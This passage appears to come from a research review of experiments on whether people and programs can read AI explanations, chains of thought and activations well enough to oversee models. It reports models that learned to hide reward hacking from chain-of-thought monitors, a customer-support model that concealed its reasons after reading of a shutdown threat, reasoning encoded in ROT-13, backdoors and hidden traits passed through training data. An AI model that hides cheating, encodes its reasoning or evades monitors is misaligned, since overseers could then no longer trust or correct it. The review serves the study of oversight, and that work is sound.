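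The maps contained the answer for some cues and images but not for others. On hand X-rays with the tag in view, maps from the tag-reliant model had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. None of the four methods reliably showed reliance on the blurred background, even to someone who knew what to look for.

For X-rays without the tag, the researchers compared the reliant model's maps with the normal model's, reasoning that a user would have no cause for concern if the two looked alike. They report that the maps did not reveal the cue, although for three of the four methods the similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale. The maps therefore differed between the models, but not in a way that would point a user to the absent tag. A user with only one model also couldn't make this comparison.

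The comparison on tagged images is more damaging to the method. On dog images with a tag, SmoothGrad maps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not. Gradient maps scored higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71). By this measure, a highlighted tag is hardly any evidence that the model uses the tag. The high scores from 2020 had no such comparison, so they do not establish that those maps encoded the defect.

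For the human part of the study, 200 people judged dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers randomly chose some of them to be warned about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has named in advance, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. A control condition showed predictions only. These are the median ratings:

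| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Cue-reliant model, no warning | Cue-reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores gave the cue-reliant model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works for a cue the user does not know about. Among people without a warning, each of the three explanations still lowered the cue-reliant model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference from the control. Influential training images also lowered the normal model's median to 3, so they seem to have made people more wary of every model.

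Concept scores let a warned reader look up the suspected cue by name and see its score. With SmoothGrad maps, the reader has to infer from the highlighting whether the model relies on the cue. At least for the tag on dog images, the highlighting looked much the same whether or not the model used the tag, so even an expert might have done little better with the maps.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they used image classifiers, and a heat map over pixels has little in common with a labelled attribution graph from a large language model. The toxicity audit by Guo and colleagues is closer to current practice, but it had no human readers.

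### Dependencies between sentences of written reasoning

Anyone who knows the language can understand each sentence in a chain of thought, but it is harder to know what effect each sentence had. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on.

They established the correct answers by deletion. Let q be the problem, s_1 to s_{t−1} the sentences written so far, and M(…) the sentence that the model writes next. To test an earlier sentence s_c, they delete it, keep all the others and let the model write sentence t again. The later sentence depends on the earlier one if the new version has a different meaning:

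s_c → s_t if and only if M(q, s_1, …, s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s_1, …, s_{t−1} without s_c)

The researchers never delete the sentence just before the target, because the model would write that sentence again. The model always takes the most probable next token, so random sampling cannot cause the difference. Another language model rates the similarity of the old and new versions. A rating of 2 or lower counts as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and the researchers exclude ratings in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and found no errors.

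The texts came from two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, working on 15 school arithmetic problems. Each of the 50 test questions marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences. Deleting exactly one of the four changed the target, and participants saw how the target would begin after that deletion as a hint. The researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. All had a degree and spoke English as their first language, and the best scorers earned a bonus. They gave 4,000 responses, spending a median of 44 seconds on each.

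One question concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step"
- D: an announcement that the model will look at the components

The correct answer is C. If the researchers delete it, the model starts planning instead of writing the target, with "So first, maybe I should find". B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the number in the target, but the model still writes a sentence with the same meaning as the target when B is deleted, presumably because the problem also gives the length of a sprint.

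Participants chose the correct sentence 29.0% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Education, a technical background and experience with AI made no significant difference, and people who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right.

Pooling the participants' answers helped only a little. At least half of them chose the same option on 25 of the 50 questions, but that option was correct on only 10 of the 25, or 40%. (The paper's abstract gives 42%.) People who were guessing would not have agreed so often. The participants shared a view of how the text fitted together, and that view was wrong on 15 of those questions.

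Accuracy also varied by model, at 37.8% on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on texts by Qwen-3. The same intuitions therefore helped somewhat with DeepSeek-R1 but were worse than guessing with Qwen-3.

This is a reading gap only if the text contains the answer. The correct answer depends on the model as well as the text, since another model given the same sentences might rely on different ones. Anyone who can run the model can get every answer right by repeating the researchers' deletions, but even a highly skilled reader with only the text may be unable to. Levy and colleagues compare their participants only with chance, not with a program that predicts the dependencies from the text. The sentences are plain and no target comes after the twentieth, so neither difficult wording nor length hid the answers. But the text may not have contained them, and the experiment can't distinguish that from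 misjudgement by the participants.

For another question, the text probably lacked the information readers needed to find the answer. After working out the price of 16 glasses, the model writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants traced this to the calculation of the discounted price, but the correct answer was the first sentence of the text, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model goes straight on to state the total. This effect seems hard to infer from the text. Because the model always takes the most probable token, a deletion that slightly shifts the balance between two nearly equal options can replace one sentence with another.

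Like an edit to activations, a deletion can miss a real dependency if the model has the same fact in two places. In the sprint example, it would be a mistake to conclude that the model did not use the sentence about 60 metres. A reader who picks B may have a reasonable idea of where the model got its information and still give the wrong answer to the question asked.

The tasks also limit the finding. Both models solved all of these problems, and may not have needed the written reasoning that harder problems might require. The questions were about the next sentence rather than the final answer, and none involved misbehaviour. A reviewer who reads "Let's hack" can act on it without knowing which earlier sentence led to it. The study is more relevant to a reviewer who wants to know why a model did something, such as one who reads a model's stated reason for refusing to blackmail an engineer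 and takes it to be the cause.

### Explanations as help with decisions

Researchers have run many more experiments on people who make decisions with help from an AI system, in fields such as medicine and finance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 of these experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. The meta-analysis includes 370 effect sizes because many experiments had several conditions. Guo and colleagues mistakenly cite 370 as the number of studies.

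The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People working with an AI system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the system alone, whichever was better. Whether the system also explained its output made no significant difference to either figure. That last finding compares experiments that differed in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

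Whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments with the same design and the same AI accuracy of 73%. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are poor at a task are also poor at deciding when to trust the AI, and reviewers of raw activations would be in that position.

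Explanations did help in an experiment from 2019 in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Guo and colleagues reanalyse it with their value-of-information framework. Without explanations, the participants' judgements captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text, which left plenty of room for improvement. These are the gains in accuracy from three kinds of explanation:

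| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten words with the most weight in the classifier, highlighted | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews, one from each predicted class | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Ten random words, highlighted | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

The random highlights produced most of the gain, even though they contain no information about which words matter. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully, but the reanalysis does not settle this. Guo and colleagues estimate that the real highlights conveyed 40 to 50% of the text's value by themselves, although they had to recreate the highlights because the original data did not include them. The content of the real highlights was therefore useful, but it may account for as little as 3 of the 10 points. Without the random condition, it would have been natural to credit the content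 with all 10.

Guo and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The explanations added little to what people had already worked out from the text, and the framework could have predicted this from a pilot without explanations.

### What experiments with people can establish

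Only an experiment with people could have revealed that random highlighting improves accuracy on the hotel reviews. But neither the 2020 study of attribution maps nor the study of written reasoning has a benchmark, and without one, a low score does not show that people overlooked something.

Recruiting more participants doesn't make up for testing few models. In a 2020 experiment, 54 people judged a single model that relied on backgrounds. The 80 readers of written reasoning saw texts by only two models, and they were 17 points more accurate on one model's texts than on the other's. Those two models date from 2025 and the others are older, so results for a current model could easily differ.

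Most of the participants were not specialists in overseeing AI, which may matter. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to build a larger meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, covering 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, benefited less from AI help than other participants. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, unlike in the earlier, mostly non-generative data. Both findings are exploratory, because the experiments differ in other respects and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. They still give reason to doubt that the older null result holds for explanations written by current models. None of this evidence shows how professional auditors would perform.

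Short sessions may also understate how well people could learn to perform. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Where people had explanations but no such feedback, they did worse than the better of human and AI alone (g = −0.31). Where they had both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than that baseline (g = 0.30), though this estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have other causes.

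If explanations are useful only with feedback, overseers will struggle to use them in ordinary monitoring, where nobody can tell them whether a model really suspected a test. They could practise on model organisms, but what they learn may not apply to properties that arose naturally.

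## Experiments with machine readers of attributions, training data and written reasoning

Most participants in those experiments had no practice with feedback, but a program can get it. Researchers can tamper with hundreds of models, label each one as tampered or clean, and train a classifier on the labels. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem from 2020. A trojan is a backdoor that responds to a trigger in the input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's results.

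### Classifiers trained on attribution maps

One TrojAI team, from the research institute SRI International, looked for anomalies in models' attribution patterns. In outline, researchers who build a classifier that uses attributions first collect clean and tampered models, run each on a set of inputs and compute an attribution map for every input. They condense each model's maps into a fixed-length list of numbers, such as the share of attribution that falls on the top few pixels. They then train the classifier to predict "tampered" or "clean" from these lists and score it on models that were not used to train it.

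A classifier like this can use differences that people would miss. In the 2020 study, for example, two maps looked similar but ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders.

Tampering is hard to detect when none of the inputs contains the trigger, because the model may then behave much like a clean one and its maps may look normal too. Reese and colleagues class SRI's method with trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to an input that would set off the trojan. They call this "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, though it needs a lot of computation. Looking for statistical anomalies in the weights was faster but worked poorly on large models. These assessments cover whole families of methods, so they don't show how much the attributions contributed.

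Detectors built for images often failed on language models, and teams needed substantial work to adapt them. The labels were also not entirely clear-cut. Models that nobody has tampered with can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit just like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model is wrong according to the label but may have found a real weakness.

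Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. There are too many possible text inputs to search, and the trigger may be an abstract concept rather than a particular word. A classifier trained on attribution maps therefore cannot be used as is to check current models alongside human reviewers.

### Reasoning in a cipher

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested a second reader as a translator. They tried to recover a model's encoded reasoning from its activations without telling the decoder the code.

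They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model with 70 billion parameters. They collected its responses to ordinary user prompts and converted the reasoning in them to ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so that "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". After they finetuned the model on about 85,500 of these responses, it reasoned in cipher and answered in English.

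The test had 50 questions with two intermediate steps, such as naming the capital of the state where America's first woman in space was born. The model answered 72% of them correctly. Its reasoning, converted back to English, named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time. These figures measure the quality of the model's reasoning, not the decoder's accuracy.

The decoder has three stages:

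1. The logit lens reads a word from each activation. A language model normally converts only its final layer into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. While the model was spelling out a word in cipher, its intermediate-to-late layers favoured the English word, most strongly around layer 58.
2. A program strings these words together and drops repeats. For a question about the US president in 1905, the output includes "need find out where Roosevelt was born".
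3. A small language model, Llama-8B, receives the fragments and reconstructs a readable paragraph.

A larger model then graded each paragraph from 0 to 10 for similarity to the true reasoning. Grades were much higher for layer 58 than for layer 40. Keeping only the words with high scores helped, but averaging over neighbouring layers made little difference. Fang and Marks plot the grades and describe the accuracy as "substantial".

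They call the method unsupervised because no stage of the decoder knows the cipher. But they identified layer 58 as the best layer by comparing its words with the true translation, which an overseer facing an unknown code wouldn't have. The third stage may also add facts that aren't in the activations. Given "Roosevelt", "born" and "New York", Llama-8B could supply Albany as the state capital whether or not the activations contained it. Such confabulation would do the most harm where the model's reasoning contained a mistake, because the paraphrase might correct the mistake and so hide it.

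ROT-13 is an easy case for several reasons. Anyone who recognises it can decode the text without looking at activations. It preserves word order, and each enciphered word has exactly one English equivalent for the logit lens to find. The model also learned the cipher through light finetuning on translations of its own English reasoning, and Fang and Marks point out that this may have left its English-based internal representations largely intact. A code that emerged during reinforcement learning might be compressed or have no word-for-word translation. The experiment shows that a decoder can work when the model still represents its reasoning in English internally, but not how often models would do so.

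### Grading reasoning for a human reader

Developers also need to notice when a model's reasoning starts to drift towards something people can't read. The grading method by Emmons and colleagues is a cheap way to do this. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigns the grades for legibility and coverage by these definitions:

| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unintelligible, or in a different language from the prompt | None of the necessary reasoning |
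| 1 | Only small pieces make sense | Just a few relevant steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't | Some steps, with several important ones missing |
| 3 | Mostly clear, with occasional difficult phrases | Most of the necessary steps |
| 4 | Completely clear and in the language of the prompt | All the reasoning needed to reach the answer |

They grade only correct answers to hard problems, because the model may not have needed the text to solve an easy problem, and a muddled text on a failed problem may only reflect the model's confusion.

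A model is an odd judge of whether a person could follow a text, because it may easily read what a person can't. A grader that can decode Base64 still has to mark it as illegible to an ordinary reader. Emmons and colleagues tested their grader by damaging good chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language reduced the legibility score to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and deleting steps lowered the coverage score, so the grader does detect crude damage. They also wrote test cases with known scores, but they used the same cases to improve the grader's instructions, so its agreement with those scores is weak evidence of its accuracy.

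Neither check measures how well people understand undamaged reasoning. The five graded models scored 97 to 100% for legibility and 95 to 99% for coverage. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% for legibility, yet participants in the study by Levy and colleagues who read its texts could identify only 38% of the time which sentence a later one depended on. These results are compatible because a reader can follow every sentence without knowing which ones influenced the model.

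Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded its own reasoning, and the two Gemini models had the highest legibility scores. To check for bias, Emmons and colleagues repeated the grading with Gemini 2.5 Flash and got similar results. This makes it less likely that a model favours its own text, but the check would not have detected a preference shared by both Gemini models.

### Reasoning that helps a weaker model

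If the second reader is a smaller model, researchers can test directly whether it can use the text. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) take a chain of thought that led a large model to the right answer and cut it off partway. They give a weak model the problem and this opening, and it continues from there. They then repeat the test with longer openings. Transfer utility is the weak model's average accuracy over all the openings. If it is right 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% of the time at four evenly spaced cuts, the transfer utility is 55%.

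They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. Their headline finding is that reasoning by the most accurate and the most concise models ranks lowest for transfer utility. The ranks give only partial support to the part about accuracy:

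| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

The two most accurate models rank low on transfer utility, but the next two rank first and third. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, though the average ranks of the 12 models give only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Longer texts tend to help weak models more, and length is a better predictor than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.68. The ranking changes little when the openings stop before the answer first appears, so it is not just a result of texts giving away the answer early.

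GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage under the rubric, but its reasoning is among the least useful to a weak model. A text can be clear to a capable grader while leaving out steps that a weak reader needs.

Transfer utility matters for oversight if it predicts how well a weak model can check a stronger one. Roytburg and colleagues asked Phi-3-Mini to judge whether chains of thought were correct. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of its error flags that were right) with the share of errors it caught. On naturally occurring errors in mathematics, F1 was 0.80 for chains from Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.85 for those from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.47 for those from GPT-OSS-120B. Across models, the correlation between transfer utility and precision was 0.87, but this fell to 0.48 after adjusting for length.

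On the logic puzzles, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. On the science questions, no positive relationship remained after adjusting for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the facts to check a scientific claim, however clearly it is written. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, this is an elicitation error.

### Training data that passes on a hidden trait

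Sometimes a capable machine reader misses the answer as well. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that one model can pass a trait to another through training data that seems to have nothing to do with the trait. They call this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as wolves.
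2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains something other than numbers and separators.
4. They finetune a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about wolves.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded questions 100 times each.

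With Qwen2.5-7B as teacher and student, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% when the student's training and test conversations both began with Qwen's default instructions. The share reached 97.9% when both began with instructions that called the model ChatGPT.

In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to lists of names and minerals, answers to common-sense questions and summaries of news stories. They used fixed rules to remove references to the animal, then had GPT-4.1 look for any that remained. The preference still passed to the student in all eight tasks they report, though not for every animal. A preference for whales transferred through news summaries almost 100% of the time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

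GPT-4.1 also read the training data, and it passed data that later changed the student. The data does encode the trait, because finetuning a copy of the original model on it and asking the copy about its favourite animal can recover the trait. But an overseer would have to know to ask about animals.

Cloud and colleagues' theory suggests why reading the data is so ineffective. As Egan and colleagues recount it, if teacher and student start with the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The effect depends on how the data relate to those parameters, so a reader who looks only for meaning can miss it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, in many configurations, students still acquire the teacher's trait when the data are paraphrased.

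The effect is fragile in open models. Nief and colleagues find that it disappears when finetuning updates all of the student's parameters instead of only a small add-on (LoRA). It also mostly disappears when the instructions at the start of the conversation differ between training and testing. The 50.4% for wolves fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed those instructions for the test. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in some OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its finetuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply there.

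A later paper, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), looks for the trait in a model's activations and gradients. It compares the model's average activations on 512 samples of tainted numbers with those on 512 ordinary ones. When the teacher had received its trait through a prompt, neither activations nor gradients revealed anything relevant. Gradients partly revealed traits induced by altering the teacher's activations, but the researchers say they would probably have missed these traits without knowing what to look for.

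A model's probabilities may contain more information than the model can report. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses the likelihood that a model assigns to a text to decide between two hypotheses about the intention behind it. This method picks up signals that a model misses when it is simply asked to classify the text. It has to be calibrated for each model and each pair of hypotheses, so the overseer must already have a suspicion to test.

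Egan and colleagues remove that requirement by examining what the data do to a student. They finetune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record how each dataset changes the parameters. The trait should change them in much the same way every time, while the skills involved vary from task to task. Let Δ̄ be the average change and S the matrix that describes how the changes vary between datasets. The estimated direction of the trait is

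û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

For example, suppose four datasets move the parameters by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 2, 10 and 10 along the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The two sets of numbers are uncorrelated, so applying S⁻¹ divides each average by the variance of its set. The variances are 0.01 and 16, which gives 100 for the trait and about 0.4 for the skill. The result therefore points almost entirely towards the trait.

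Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the parameter changes caused by a tenth. This removed the preference for the animal with little effect on the student's performance at the task. When they subtracted several times as much, the model began to mention the animal in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An overseer could therefore discover the trait without guessing it first. The reason this works is not obvious, because subtracting more than the full amount pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, which might be expected to make the model averse to the animal.

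The method returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so someone still has to interpret the result. It also needs several datasets from the same teacher. Egan and colleagues tested it on a single 7-billion-parameter model, using animal preferences that the same prompt had induced in every task. The method assumes that every dataset transmits the trait in the same way, which might not hold for a trait that appears only under certain conditions, such as a backdoor.

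### Training models to write more readable reasoning

Instead of improving the reader, developers can try to improve the signal. Anwar and colleagues reward a model during training when its chain of thought carries information about its output. For each prompt x, the model writes K chains of thought, z_1 to z_K, each followed by an output. The reward for the output o_i is based on

log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log [ (1/K) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k) ]

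This score compares an output's probability after its own chain of thought with its average probability after all K chains of thought. Suppose K is 4, and an output's probability is 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the score is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98 nats. If all four chains of thought were equally vague, the output would have the same probability after each, and the score would be zero. Anwar and colleagues use groups of 16 and divide the score by the length of the output. The calculation needs no labels for misbehaviour.

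They tested the reward in three environments, each with a flaw that lets the model get the task reward by cheating. In a programming task based on the MBPP dataset, the code has to pass two tests shown to the model, and a hidden third test checks whether the solution is general. In a mathematics task, any negative number counts as correct. In the third task, the model translates mathematical statements into Lean 4, a formal language, and is rewarded for any statement that compiles, even a meaningless one. The main experiments used 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Another Qwen model, the monitor, judged from the prompt and chain of thought whether the model being trained was cheating.

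When the model was trained on the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply in the mathematics and Lean tasks, even though training did not penalise honest reasoning. The model wrote plausible reasoning and then gave an output that exploited the flaw. Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor made the concealment worse in all three environments. When Anwar and colleagues added the information reward, cheating disappeared in the programming task, never appeared in mathematics and became less common in Lean. In programming and mathematics, the monitor was eventually about as accurate as when the researchers used the true labels to reward reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict.

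*Monitorability as a Free Gift* finds that ordinary reinforcement learning on the task alone can make reasoning easier to monitor, but this depends strongly on diverse training data that include instruction-following. For flawed rewards, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a different remedy. A language model compares outputs that earned different rewards and describes what the reward seems to favour. If a description is successful, the trained model earns more by discussing the reward, which makes the exploit visible to a monitor.

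Anwar and colleagues also graded the final models with the rubric by Emmons and colleagues. These are the coverage scores, out of 4:

| Rewards used in training | Programming | Mathematics | Lean 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility scores were above 3.9 in every case, including for the models that hid their cheating. In mathematics, even coverage scores were nearly the same for the model that learned to fool the monitor (3.27) and the one that did not (3.33). By design, the rubric does not cover whether the output follows from the reasoning, so a developer who relied on it alone could miss this kind of concealment.

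A model could earn the information reward just by copying its answer into the chain of thought. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with prompts that explained what the evaluator rewards. They found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in about 1% of cases and concluded that current models do not seem to game it. With one of the prompts, however, the share of chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, while coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52.

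In their follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues turn the information reward into a separate stage after ordinary training. This stage concentrates on the least informative chains of thought. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, to discourage it from developing a private code. They applied it to models whose reasoning earlier training had damaged. One was a programming model that had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor. Another was a customer-support model that denied product defects and had learned, from documents that described a monitor and a threat to shut the model down, to conceal its reasons.

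| | Programming, before | Programming, after | Customer support, before | Customer support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that cheat or deceive | 86% | 27% | 56% | 25% |
| Share of these that the monitor catches | 1% | 37% | 40% | 93% |
| Outputs that cheat or deceive undetected | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

False alarms in the programming task rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning made it about as long, but the monitor then caught only 4% of the cheating, so length does not explain the gain. Much of the improvement came from a change in the model's behaviour rather than from the model describing the same behaviour more openly. In the programming task, the model shifted towards chains of thought that it could already turn into correct code. The monitor still missed almost two-thirds of the remaining cheating.

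Training a third model to be brief had removed some of its reasoning and lowered its combined score for legibility and coverage on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The new stage recovered 56% of the drop in score and kept 80% of the reduction in length, but for this model a simple reward for longer reasoning was competitive.

The method also helped with a model that had no such damage. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor that read part of the chain of thought became 5 to 11 percentage points better at predicting whether the response would be safe. A linear probe on the model's activations improved by 3 to 9 points, so the training made the outcome easier to predict from the activations as well as from the text. Anwar and colleagues have not yet established whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

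Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, object that the information reward can encourage a model to include information unrelated to the property being monitored. They instead train models to describe how something in the prompt, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive, influenced them. They try three methods. In the first, the model learns from examples written by a copy of itself that had extra guidance. In the second, the copy gives feedback on the model's own attempts. In the third, other models judge the reasoning and supply a reward.

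They also show that a common score for such training can be too high. A model might have given the suggested answer without the suggestion, and separate runs with and without it can't show which individual answers the suggestion caused. Suppose the model gives that answer 60% of the time with the suggestion and 20% without it, and the monitor flags half of the 60% as influenced. The suggestion caused at least two-thirds of those answers. If it caused exactly two-thirds, the monitor may have caught anywhere from 25% to 75% of the answers it caused, depending on which ones the monitor flagged, but the usual score reports only the 75%.

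Fu and colleagues find that all three methods generally improve scores based on either bound. But for Qwen3.5-4B on logic problems with a suggested answer, learning from feedback on its own attempts raised the score based on the upper bound by 12 points and lowered the score based on the lower bound by 6, so the monitor may have become better or worse at catching the answers that the suggestion caused.

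## Experiments with machine readers of activations

Training can make a model write out more of its reasoning, but some of what it computes never appears in its text. The model's activations record this computation in a form that people cannot read, so researchers train programs to read them. The simplest, called a probe, outputs a score. More recent ones are language models that answer questions about an activation or describe it in English.

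### What a probe recovers

A linear probe has a weight for every entry of an activation h. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, so that the probability

p = σ( w · h + b )

is high for texts with the property and low for the others. Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the predictions match the labels as well as possible. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and uses the result as w. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), w is (2, 0), and the probe ignores the second entry because the two groups do not differ on it.

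Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) compared what probes can recover from a model's activations with what its answer reveals in *What do your logits know?*. They showed three vision-language models pictures of three to ten geometric objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes recovered almost every attribute of the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours of objects that the question never mentioned. Only the position of the object asked about was harder to predict.

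The researchers also trained probes on the logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token. Probes on the two highest logits, for "yes" and "no", mainly recovered information that could change the answer, such as how much noise had been added to the picture. Probes on more logits could also recover the sphere's size and material and, to some degree, the properties of other objects. Many commercial models let users see the top 20 logits, so an outsider may be able to learn things that the answer leaves out. A reviewer who has the picture would gain nothing from these probes, because the picture shows all of this information.

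Fedzechkina and colleagues kept every question about a picture, and every noisy copy of it, in the same part of the data, so that a probe couldn't score well in the test by recognising pictures from its training. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, describe an experiment that did not rule out a similar shortcut. They finetuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five secret words, with four copies per word, then trained a probe to identify the word from a copy's activations. The probe was almost always right, even when the conversation had nothing to do with the word. But Bersia and Gaintseva point out that the probe may have recognised the copy instead of the word, because activations from the same 20 copies appeared in both the training and the test data. A stricter test would train the probe on three of the copies for each word and test it on the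 fourth.

The labels also limit a probe's possible outputs. The secret-word probe can output only one of the five words or "no secret", even if a model is hiding a sixth word.

### Oracles that take questions

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by finetuning a copy of the model under inspection (the target). They use it as follows:

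1. They run the target on a prompt and record its activations v_1 to v_K at one layer.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, then K question marks as placeholders, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. While the oracle processes this prompt, they add one recorded activation to the oracle's own activation h_i at each placeholder, just after its second layer:

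h_i′ = h_i + ‖h_i‖ · v_i / ‖v_i‖

4. The oracle writes its answer.

The formula rescales each recorded activation v_i to the length of the oracle's own activation h_i. If h_i has length 50 and v_i has length 200, the oracle receives v_i multiplied by 1/4. The rescaling keeps the direction of v_i but discards any information in its length.

The training data contain about a million examples of three types:

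| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The words just before or after the recorded activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example to "Is this statement true?" |
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | A short answer, for example to "What is the assistant's tone?" |

The first task needs no labels, because any text supplies the right answer. For Qwen3-8B, the full training took about 10 hours on one H100 chip. All the training activations came from ordinary models, whereas the tests used models finetuned to hide something.

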